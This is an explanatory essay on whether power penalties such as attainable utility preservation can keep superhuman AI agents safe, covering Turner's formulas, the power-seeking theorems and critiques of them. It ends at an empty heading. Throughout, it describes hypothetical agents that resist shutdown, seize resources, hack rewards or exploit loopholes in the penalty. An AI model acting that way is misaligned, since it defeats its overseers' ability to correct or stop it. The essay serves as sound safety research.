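# Can power penalties keep superhuman AI agents safe without solving value alignment?

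## The idea of penalising power instead of specifying values

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, and its reward is a number that scores them. Designers subtract a power penalty from this reward whenever an action makes the agent more able to achieve goals. The idea took shape in AI safety research between about 2015 and 2020 as an alternative to value alignment, which aims to get an AI system to pursue what humans want by giving or teaching it human values. Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, did the most to develop it. He hoped that even an agent far more capable than any person could safely pursue a crude goal, as long as gaining power along the way never increased its reward.

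### Why not write the values down?

A weak AI system told to make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account or cure a person's cancer would do so in roughly the way its owner intended. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that a very powerful system might not. It could get rid of the spam by shutting down the internet, and the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. Taken literally, the paperclip goal favours seizing the Earth's resources and then those of other planets.

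The natural fix is to add a clause forbidding the system from killing anyone. But it could imprison people instead, so we add a clause against that, and then another against making them miserable. The list has to grow with the system's power, since a more powerful system has more ways of affecting things that nobody thought to mention.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it is easy to reward an agent for making a widget but hard to penalise everything that could go wrong on the way. Designers get rewards wrong even in games. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) mention an agent that died on purpose to avoid a video game level where points were harder to earn, and another that exploited its learned reward predictor by keeping a Pong ball in play indefinitely. Such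 errors can occur because designers run out of time or make a mistake, or because people don't know how good one state of the world is compared with another.

Researchers are still studying this problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses an agent whose designer fixes a flawed reward function once, before the agent has learned anything about its environment, and considers two remedies. The designer can keep correcting the reward while the agent works, by watching it and answering its questions, which amounts to teaching it human preferences. Or the designer can restrict the agent's capabilities, for instance by cutting its training short. This requires no such teaching but limits how much good the agent can do.

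Armstrong and Levinstein hoped for a less blunt approach that would leave the agent as clever as it is, give it a rough goal, and penalise large effects on the world. The agent would then make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells and otherwise leave things alone. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates this ambition with a problem due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate, and to do nothing else. Copying the cells requires technology far beyond ours. An impact measure is meant to handle the "do nothing else" part. It is a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world, and designers can use that score as a penalty. The hope is that "change little" is easier to specify than the full range of human values.

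A rough goal can be good enough because designers usually get more than one try. Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds, in which the designers supply a function, see what goes wrong when the agent acts on it, and supply a better one. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose one round, but if it wrecks expensive machinery, they lack that machinery in every later round, however good the next reward function is. So the agent should above all stay able to do the right thing later. The paper's central idea is that an agent can often do this without any information about what the right thing is, by preserving its ability to pursue goals in general. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor.

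### Attainable utility and the shape of the penalty

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a household robot that has to bring someone coffee, the state might be that the robot is in the kitchen and the only cup is on the counter. Actions are what the robot can do next, such as picking up the cup, knocking it to the floor or standing still. The reward function R(s,a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, say 1 for handing over the coffee and 0 for everything else. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

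The optimal value V*(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts perfectly from then on. Suppose the robot needs three moves: pick up the cup, carry it, and hand it over. The reward arrives with the third move, two steps from now, so V*(s) is 0.81. The action value Q*(s,a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a first and acts perfectly afterwards. Picking up the cup gives 0.81, standing still for a step gives about 0.73 because it delays the reward, and smashing the only cup gives 0.

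Turner calls this quantity attainable utility, the most reward an agent could expect to collect from a given situation under a given reward function. This can differ from the reward the robot actually collects, and we can calculate it even for reward functions the robot isn't pursuing. Suppose another reward function gives a reward of 1 for delivering tea. If the robot breaks the cup or somebody switches it off, its attainable utility drops to zero for both coffee and tea. If it acquires a faster motor, both rise. An action that raises attainable utility for a great many reward functions makes the robot more powerful in the everyday sense, because it is better able to achieve whatever goal it might have.

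Designers then build the penalty into what the agent maximises:

R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a)

The agent's objective is the task reward minus a penalty weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the penalty, and at a very large λ it does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show what should happen in between. A robot crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break some eggs. Both acts are irreversible. With a sensible weight, the robot avoids the vase because the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut, but it still breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

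The formula contains no list of intended effects, so the outcome depends on the sizes of the numbers. The agent breaks eggs but not vases only because the omelette is worth a lot and the shortcut is worth little. If the designer sets λ too low, the agent will break vases as well.

The task reward matters just as much. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties in the training of present-day agents, though the penalties are for breaking checkable rules, not for gaining power. When the reward for success was removed and the agents were trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run because the agents drifted into behaviour that broke no rules but accomplished nothing.

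### From changes in the world to changes in ability

Armstrong and Levinstein, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote their paper in 2015 and posted it in 2017. Their formula already has the general form, U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty and μ takes the place of λ. They put an upper limit on u so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an enormous penalty. Their baseline for comparison is a world in which the AI never switched on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

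The way to measure the difference between the two worlds is less obvious, because anything an AI does moves atoms, and the disturbance spreads. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, among other options, describing the world by millions or even billions of assorted facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI is penalised for changing the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI taking over the planet would presumably affect at least one of them. They concede that an AI already in control could set all these variables to whatever values it liked, so the measure has to detect a takeover early.

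Victoria Krakovna's group at DeepMind replaced the list of facts with a measure of what remains possible. Earlier methods penalised an agent for making its starting state unreachable. But breaking one vase already does that, so breaking a hundred adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead score how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The penalty, which they call relative reachability, is the average loss in these scores across all states, with gains counted as zero. Breaking a hundred vases puts far more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

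They also showed why the starting state is a poor baseline. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for every irreversible departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline instead compares the agent's action with what would happen if it did nothing. This removes the reason to interfere, because the customer would eat the sushi anyway.

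Turner's first attempt, early in 2018, also looked at the state of the world, tracking which objects turned into which others. By that measure, painting a vase red counts as an impact, while locking a person in a room hardly counts. Physical measures can also go wrong on a much larger scale. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that would be a far larger impact than killing every human being.

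Later that year Turner dropped the assumption that impact is mainly about physical change and introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), a family of penalties on changes in an agent's attainable utility. The reasoning starts from what people mean when they call something a big deal. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are late but not to anyone else, even though the cars are in the same places for everybody. The jam's impact on each person depends on how much it changes their ability to get what they want. Armstrong and Levinstein had come close to this idea when they suggested checking whether the AI's presence makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions, but they treated it as one option among several.

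Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), pointed out a gap in the argument. When a robot breaks its owner's vase, the loss that matters is the owner's, but AUP measures what the robot can do. Turner's answer was partly practical, since designers know which actions a robot can take but would find it hard to say the same of a human. There is also some connection between the robot's abilities and people's losses, because if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how badly off they can end up. Turner granted that the match is imperfect, since a robot might be able to do things its owner can't.

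The reward functions used to measure ability are called auxiliary rewards, because the agent is never asked to pursue them.

In the 2019 experiments, a computer generated goals at random. Turner and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their small test worlds, preserving the agent's ability to pursue these meaningless goals tended to preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

From the start, AUP penalised gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage robots from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch off a misbehaving robot. If it does nothing, it will be unable to attain anything. Hiding somewhere in the factory would therefore raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal, and only a penalty on gains would discourage it from hiding.

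Over the next two years, gains in power became the main concern. *Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated essays that Turner began in 2019, opens by suggesting that a good impact measure could be the first safeguard anyone had proposed that might restrain a powerful agent whatever was wrong with its goal. Turner no longer tried to prevent every side effect of such agents. If unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reason to seek power (Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture), then penalising the agent for gaining power should be enough to prevent catastrophe. Random-reward AUP, which uses randomly generated auxiliary rewards, remained a tool against side effects. For superhuman agents, Turner proposed agent-reward AUP, which uses the agent's own task reward to measure the change in its power.

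The idea was attractive, as Turner put it in 2020, because no information about human values goes into the penalty. Designers could get such a value-agnostic penalty right even if they were confused about ethics or disagreed about it. Turner was hopeful but not certain, and put the chance that any simple formula would avert catastrophe at 25%, even assuming the agent optimised what its designers wrote down.

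Critics object that a penalty strong enough to rule out catastrophe will also rule out most useful work. They also argue that nobody can separate the effects that matter from the many that don't without drawing on human values after all.

### Safe for what?

People disagree about the proposal partly because they hold it to different standards. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who regularly takes part in debates on alignment, distinguished AI that is safe for general use from AI that is only safe enough to use for reducing the risk of human extinction. An AI that is safe for general use can invent a better widget or help someone get ahead in life without harmful side effects. The standard is lower for an AI used only to reduce extinction risk, because smaller harms may be acceptable when the alternative is extinction. Dai read AUP as aiming only for the lower standard of avoiding catastrophic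 side effects, and inferred that people could not safely use an AI for ordinary goals if AUP were its only safeguard.

That seems right for a penalty that applies only to gains in power. A robot that walks through a vase gains no power, so it receives no penalty. Random-reward AUP is closer to the everyday standard. In the AXRP interview, Turner distinguished two corresponding hopes. The practical one is that a robot could do its task without breaking things. The more ambitious one is that a very general AI with an imperfect objective could do something fairly good without changing the world too much. An experiment in which an agent steers around a crate provides evidence about the practical hope, but much less about the ambitious one.

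The lower standard is also harder to use than it sounds, because some of the tasks that would justify it, such as stopping somebody else's dangerous AI, require a lot of power. Turner acknowledged that the penalty hinders an agent with good aims as much as one with bad aims, and did not expect a penalised agent to secure the future on its own.

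## Whether an agent that gains no power would cause no catastrophe

A penalty on gains in power can prevent catastrophes only to the extent that catastrophes come from such gains. Turner, writing online as TurnTrout (February 2020), proposed in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives".

A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it is optimal for a goal if no other policy would earn more reward. Turner calls a goal aligned if, for an agent that cares enough about the distant future, every optimal policy does what people want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike would do this to agents with almost any goal, and Turner thinks most human catastrophes would too.

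Two claims support the conjecture. The first is that people who still control their future can still do well in the long run. Human values are complicated, but people with energy, time and competence can still satisfy them after most setbacks. The second is that a realistic agent has a reason to take control away from people only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They fight even though their reward functions are identical, because most things that either could want require resources that the other is using. An agent that wants paperclips competes for the same resources, even though it doesn't care about power for its own sake.

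Turner named some exceptions to the conjecture. If the only optimal policy for a goal is to do nothing, the goal is unaligned but harmless. A goal of hurting people leads to catastrophe directly. An AI that mismanages the electrical grid could set off a nuclear war without gaining any power. Turner also left aside the harm that many such agents might do together. He gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it is true, an 85% chance that an agent with a faithful power penalty would cause no catastrophe. The chance of both is about 60%.

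### Turning the conjecture round

The case for a power penalty relies on the contrapositive of the conjecture. If catastrophes come from power-seeking, then an agent with no reason to seek power has no reason to cause a catastrophe. Inferring "if not B, then not A" from "if A, then B" is valid, but the conjecture is a claim about what tends to happen and why, rather than an if-then statement.

Joe Collman illustrated the difference in a comment on TurnTrout's essay. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. It doesn't follow that they would tend to live if they had oxygen, because they would still be in a vacuum, which would kill them more slowly. In the same way, power-seeking might be only the quickest route from a bad goal to a catastrophe, and an agent that gains no power might still cause one by a slower route.

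Suppose that out of 100 dangerous goals, 95 lead to catastrophe through power and 5 lead there in some other way. A perfect power penalty would not prevent catastrophe from the 5. It may not prevent it from all of the 95 either, since an agent whose preferred plan is penalised too heavily will look for the best plan that remains, and that plan may be destructive too. The penalised agent also pursues an unusual, deliberately designed goal, its task reward minus a penalty, so what is typical of unaligned goals may not apply to it.

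Turner replied to readers that he meant a stronger claim: for any goal that doesn't value harm for its own sake, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. This version does allow the inference. It is also much easier to refute, because a single counterexample is enough, whereas a claim about tendencies allows exceptions. Collman asked for the stronger wording to become the official one because he feared that people would otherwise accept the weak claim and then draw conclusions that only the strong one supports.

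Another reader soon proposed a possible counterexample. An AI health assistant gets its highest score when its owner isn't ill, which includes when the owner is dead. Killing the owner brings the assistant no power and probably reduces what it has, because other people will switch it off. Turner agreed that a penalised agent might do this sort of harm, but said it wouldn't be a catastrophe in his sense of the word. That is true of one death, but an agent scored on how few sick people there are in the world could have the same reason to kill a great many.

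### A catastrophe without a gain in power

Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, doubted the conjecture because global disasters such as pandemics, accidental nuclear wars and extreme climate change don't require anyone to take over the world. Krakovna argued that the world is fragile enough for a superintelligent AI to trigger such a disaster without taking over.

In Krakovna's example, an AI working in a biology laboratory receives reward for designing new viruses. One of the viruses escapes and kills most or all life on the planet, but the escape does not make the AI better at designing viruses. Agent-reward AUP measures power as the ability to earn the task reward, so it does not penalize the AI for the pandemic. Reading a biology textbook does incur a penalty, because what the AI learns will help it design more viruses.

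Turner had argued earlier in the same exchange that power-seeking may be the main way a sufficiently intelligent system does damage. Such a system would realise that breaking vases gets it into trouble, and would leave them alone as long as people had power over it. Keeping people in power would therefore also prevent many smaller harms. Turner added that if researchers can't solve power-seeking, they certainly can't solve both power-seeking and side effects, so it made sense to start with power.

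This works well for vases but less well for the virus, because an agent can get into trouble for an accident only if somebody survives it. A clever agent might still contain the virus to keep its laboratory open and its rewards coming. But people would then be safe only because the task reward happens to depend on people running the laboratory. If the equipment could run without staff, the agent would lack even that reason. Greater intelligence would presumably prevent mainly the accidents that the agent has some reason to avoid.

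Rohin Shah, who worked with Turner on the mathematics of power-seeking, offered a more modest defence of the conjecture. He thought that safety researchers should mainly try to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes on purpose, without promising to prevent accidents. If the virus escapes by accident, the example is an objection to the claim that an agent that gains no power will cause no catastrophe, but not to a power penalty meant only to prevent deliberate catastrophes. Turner kept his 70% estimate but added a note that Krakovna had given reasons for thinking otherwise.

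### From the agent's power to people's options

Shah had a different worry, about the mechanism that is supposed to connect the penalty to human safety. He set it out as a chain of steps:

1. An event affects people to the extent that it changes their ability to get what they want.
2. To prevent catastrophe, then, a penalty has to protect people's ability to get what they want.
3. The agent wants something different from what people want, since otherwise nobody would need a penalty.
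4. The penalty limits the agent's ability to get what the agent wants.

This leaves the gap that Filan pointed out between what the agent can do and what people can do. Shah suggested that the agent's overall power might connect the two. As long as this power stays low, everybody else can pursue their goals about as well as they could if the agent didn't exist. So if limiting the agent's ability to pursue its own goal also keeps its overall power low, people are safe.

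Shah understood the conjecture to say roughly that an agent with little power leaves everyone else free. But he didn't believe the penalty would keep the agent's power low unless the designers made it so strong that the agent did nothing.

The claim that Shah did not challenge also has a gap, because a rule against gaining power still permits harm that brings the agent no power. In one of Turner's own illustrations, someone seizes a settlement, fortifies it and hires guards to keep the owner out. The intruder gains what the owner loses, so the rule forbids the seizure. But if the settlement burns down, the owner loses it and nobody gains anything, so the rule permits the fire. Turner's asteroid is the extreme case, since it ruins nearly everyone's prospects and improves no one's.

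An agent can also have power without taking it from anyone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each of them could choose the toppings for everybody. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Tarsney does expect at least some rivalry for power when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. But even complete rivalry in that sense would only mean that people lose power whenever the agent gains it, and Turner needs the reverse, that the agent has gained power whenever people lose it.

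Turner usually responded to cases of pure destruction by asking what motive an agent would have to kill someone if the death didn't make it more powerful. For many goals, it may have none. But the health assistant has a motive, because the death itself earns the reward, and the laboratory AI could do harm without a motive, because it has no reason to be careful.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

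There is better support for the idea that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power in the first place. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. They define the power of an agent in state s as its average attainable utility over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

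Here E is an average over reward functions R drawn from some distribution, and V* is the attainable utility for each of them. In this paper, rewards depend only on the state. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction at the front converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step. Without it, the total would typically grow without limit as γ approached 1.

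As a small example, suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to any one of three end states and stay there permanently. We draw a reward for each state uniformly between 0 and 1, and assume that the agent cares so much about the distant future that only the final state matters.

After shutdown, the agent receives the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2 across reward functions, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. At the junction, the agent can pick the best of three rewards. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the best of them averages 3/4. Shutdown is the right choice only if its reward is the highest of the four, which happens for one reward function in four. With 99 end states instead of three, it would happen for one in a hundred, and the POWER of the junction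 would be 0.99.

These figures depend on how we drew the rewards, but the theorems don't. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, can be distributed over shutdown and the three end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and the agent does better by staying on in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They start from any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

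The main theorem about options compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, each of which the agent can reach only by taking that action. If the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with the states relabelled, at least as many shuffled versions of a reward function favour the first action as favour the second. The first action also tends to lead to more POWER. The proof pairs reward functions. Whenever one favours the action with fewer options, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours the action with more.

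This becomes a safety problem when the agent can be shut down. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, shutdown is a single final state among many, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

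This is not true by definition, because agents don't always do best by seeking POWER. In a counterexample in the paper's appendix, going north gives the agent access to three end states, and going north-east gives it access to two of them. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only one reward function in three, because for the others it is a detour.

The proofs are about optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems rarely behave optimally, and Turner and colleagues stress that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. A more serious limitation for the premise of a power penalty is that they had no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. They conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but the theorems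 don't show this. The theorems also don't imply that an agent without power is harmless.

### How far the theorems apply to real agents

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The power-seeking theorems support the claim that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown. This explains why an AI already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why an AI would try to take over in the first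 place.

Thorstad also objects that the models make the agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The models also include almost no assumptions about the people who design the agents. The result that any good reward function has many bad rearrangements shows only that designers should use some judgement, and they would do that without the result.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a revised version of the paper, develops this point about rearrangements with an example. Thorstad supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but makes crime hardly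 any more likely. That likelihood depends on how people acquire their values, and the theorems don't model how an agent acquires its own.

His other main argument replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside it but can never leave. In the small case above, suppose Dreamland has nine states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. For three out of four reward functions, the best of the twelve possible final states is now in Dreamland. If the number of states predicted behaviour, designers could make most agents harmless by adding more of these states. But a sensible agent would presumably see that they are much the same and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

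This seems a strong objection to inferring probabilities from the theorems. Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may find it hard to avoid one that rewards harmful power-seeking. Turner later regretted how people used the theorems to predict the behaviour of trained systems.

Thorstad concedes that the mathematics is correct and that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. It wouldn't surprise him if artificial agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and he has no doubt that training will sometimes produce faulty goals that nobody detects. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to show that agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power, which doesn't mean that they won't.

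His evidence for optimism is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could therefore recognise in conversation that the plan was monstrous, but this is weak evidence about how an agent would act if its training had rewarded only cures.

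If Thorstad is right, a power penalty guards against a danger that is less likely than Turner feared. The penalty could still be useful, but accidents like the escaped virus, which it does not penalize, would make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power by default. His agents face a tree of choices and chance events, and they choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Their goals are random in the loose sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no goal is ruled out in advance, and the agents aren't indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves that if one option lets such an agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option widens, in every direction, the range of what the agent can bring about, the agent will choose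 it with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Extra money or energy might widen the range in roughly this way.

Most real choices are less simple, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. Which option gives the agent more power depends on what it wants. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with any other will take the first, because it can then be certain of avoiding that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead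 of 1/9.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so we can predict that an agent would be tempted by it without knowing much about the agent's goal. In a world with many strong rivals, like today's, we may be able to predict very little from the argument. Tarsney also concedes that the goals of actual AI systems may be nothing like random, and that designers may be able to train away the tendency to seek power.

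The exception fits the agents for which Turner proposed agent-reward AUP, since superhuman agents are the most likely to have such an opportunity. According to Tarsney, such an agent would be tempted unless its prospects were already very good or it stood to lose a lot by seeking power. A power penalty is meant to create that loss.

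## How the penalty measures a gain in power

To create that loss, designers need a formula that gives a large number when the agent gains power and a small one when it doesn't. Turner worked one out for superhuman agents in 2020. He started from the version in his earlier experiments, in which the agent maximises

(1) R(s,a) − λ × |Q*aux(s,a) − Q*aux(s,∅)| / Q*aux(s,∅)

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, and Q*aux is the agent's attainable utility for an auxiliary reward. The penalty measures how much taking action a, instead of doing nothing, changes what the agent could attain. The vertical bars make losses count as much as gains. Dividing by Q*aux(s,∅) expresses the change as a fraction of what the agent could attain after doing nothing.

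Turner then assumed an agent that could work out all these values perfectly and at once, and looked for ways it could gain power without being penalized.

### From survival to the agent's own goal

The auxiliary reward in formula 1 could be almost anything. Turner tried survival, which gives the agent 1 for every step in which it is on and 0 otherwise. This reward contains no information about human values, but it is a good stand-in for power because an agent with money, allies or control of the planet is much harder to switch off. Turner thought the penalty would cover all the classic stories of AI catastrophe if designers compared the agent's prospects after a week of waiting instead of after a single step.

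An agent usually seeks power to pursue its own goal rather than to survive, and a very capable agent will search for plans that serve the goal without improving its chances of survival. In Turner's example, the agent builds a machine that watches its behaviour. Whenever the agent tries to maximise its survival, the machine intervenes and limits it to the survival it could have expected before, so attainable survival stays the same. But an agent that wants paperclips never triggers the machine, so it can take over as many factories as it likes while the penalty stays at zero.

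Turner's repair was to drop the stand-in and use the agent's task reward:

(2) R(s,a) − λ × |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

Agent-reward AUP replaces the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own reward, so the goal the agent pursues is also the goal used to measure its power. If that goal is making paperclips, any improvement in the agent's ability to make them counts as a gain in power.

### Leaving out the reward for the current step

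The remaining repairs are easier to explain with a small example. A robot has a hand press and earns a reward of 1 for each paperclip it makes. At every step it can make one clip, do nothing, shut itself down permanently, or spend the step swapping the hand press for a faster press that makes two clips per step. The discount factor is 0.9.

With the faster press, the robot can earn 2 at every step forever, which is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. From the starting state, its best plan is to swap presses immediately. The rewards then begin one step later, so V* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the robot does nothing for one step and then swaps, it can expect 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. If it makes a clip during that step instead, it can expect 1 + 16.2 = 17.2.

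Formula 2 penalizes the robot by λ(17.2 − 16.2) / 16.2, or about 0.06λ, for making a clip, even though the robot still has the same hand press and has gained no power. This happens because Q* includes the reward for the current action, so any reward the robot collects counts as an increase in ability. Turner wanted the penalty to apply to what the robot could do later, not to the reward it collects now.

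Let F(s,a) be the attainable utility that the agent can expect to have one step later if it takes action a now. Then Q*(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times F(s,a), and Turner's next formula keeps only the second part:

(3) R(s,a) − λ × |F(s,a) − F(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

Making a clip now incurs no penalty, because the robot ends up exactly where it would have been after doing nothing. Swapping presses incurs a penalty of λ(20 − 18) / 16.2, or about 0.12λ.

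Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this repair is safe only if the agent can't do great harm by grabbing as much reward as possible in a single step, because the penalty no longer covers that reward. If the robot could turn a hospital's equipment into ten thousand paperclips in one step and still have only its hand press afterwards, it would incur no penalty. How much this matters depends on what counts as a step. A robot that chooses a new movement ten times a second can't do much in one step, but a system whose single action is to carry out a week-long project can.

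### Dividing by the cost of doing nothing

Another weakness of the 0.12λ penalty for the faster press is that it shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. The denominator in formula 3 is what the agent could attain after doing nothing, which is already large for a powerful agent. Turner noted that even locking a superintelligent AI in a box would hardly lower its attainable utility, because it would be so good at getting out. Most other events would therefore also change its attainable utility very little.

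Comparing an action against a single step of inaction makes this worse. Suppose the designers plan to switch the agent off in five minutes. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now is measured as almost no gain in power.

Turner also doubted that equal increases in attainable utility represent equal increases in power. An agent might go from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 90% to 99% would probably involve taking power away from people.

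So he changed the denominator:

(4) R(s,a) − λ × |F(s,a) − F(s,∅)| / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

The new denominator is what the agent loses by idling for one step. In the workshop this is 18 − 16.2 = 1.8, so the penalty for swapping presses is 2λ / 1.8, or about 1.11λ. Raising the discount factor to 0.99, which gives future reward more weight, lowers the penalty under formula 3 from 0.12λ to 0.01λ, but the penalty under formula 4 falls only to 1.01λ. If doing nothing is already the best action, the denominator is zero, and under Turner's rule the agent does nothing.

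The change also fixes a flaw that a reader found in formula 1. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect which plan is best, so it shouldn't change the penalty. But under formula 3, adding 1 to every reward in the workshop lowers the penalty for the new press from 0.12λ to 0.08λ. Formula 4 divides one difference by another, so the constant cancels.

### Charging only for increases

Random-reward AUP penalises losses of ability because losing the ability to pursue many different goals is a sign of damage. That reason doesn't apply when the formula's only goal is the agent's own. The agent already has an incentive to keep its ability to earn reward, and designers may prefer it to give some up. Under formula 4, the workshop robot's penalty for shutting itself down would be (18 / 1.8)λ = 10λ, nine times the penalty for the faster press. Turner also wanted agents to be free to use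 up one-time opportunities, such as finishing a game level after which there is nothing more to earn.

His final formula therefore counts a decrease as zero:

(5) R(s,a) − λ × max(F(s,a) − F(s,∅), 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s,∅))

For the faster press, F(s,a) is 20, F(s,∅) is 18, and the denominator is 1.8, so the penalty is again 1.11λ. Turner noted that the penalty is generally at most λ. It is slightly higher here because the numerator leaves out the discount factor. The workshop robot's penalties under each formula are as follows.

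| Formula | Make a clip | Swap presses | Shut down for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: own reward | 0.06λ | 0.11λ | 1.00λ |
| 3: immediate reward left out | 0 | 0.12λ | 1.11λ |
| 4: divided by the cost of idling | 0 | 1.11λ | 10λ |
| 5: increases only | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 |

The robot is penalized once for switching to the faster press, but it keeps gaining extra clips afterward. Its total is 18 − 1.11λ if it swaps immediately and 10 if it stays with the hand press, so it swaps if λ is below 7.2. With λ at 10, it keeps the hand press and makes one clip per step with no penalty. Turner wanted the agent to behave this way, doing its task with the means it already has.

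One reader complained that the choices in the formula were ad hoc. Turner replied that nearly all of them follow from one idea, that the agent should pursue its goal but be penalized for becoming more able to pursue it. The exception was the denominator, which he found by looking for a rescaling that would make sense in many situations and that an agent couldn't exploit.

The same reader thought an agent could exploit it. If an agent would lose a lot by idling now, the denominator is large and the penalty for any gain in power is small. Suppose the workshop robot can collect a windfall of 20 clips, but only during the current step. It would now lose 20 by idling instead of 1.8, so the penalty for swapping presses falls from 1.11λ to 0.1λ. The robot has to give up the windfall to swap presses, which isn't worth it in the workshop, but an agent with more at stake might arrange such moments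 on purpose. The reader imagined one that sacrifices its chance to colonise distant galaxies in order to gain control of the Milky Way with little penalty. Turner answered that designers can cap the reward for each step, which would limit the size of a windfall, and that they could run experiments to look for odd incentives like this. He didn't consider formula 5 safe enough to put into a real superhuman system.

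### The ceiling on what the agent can attain

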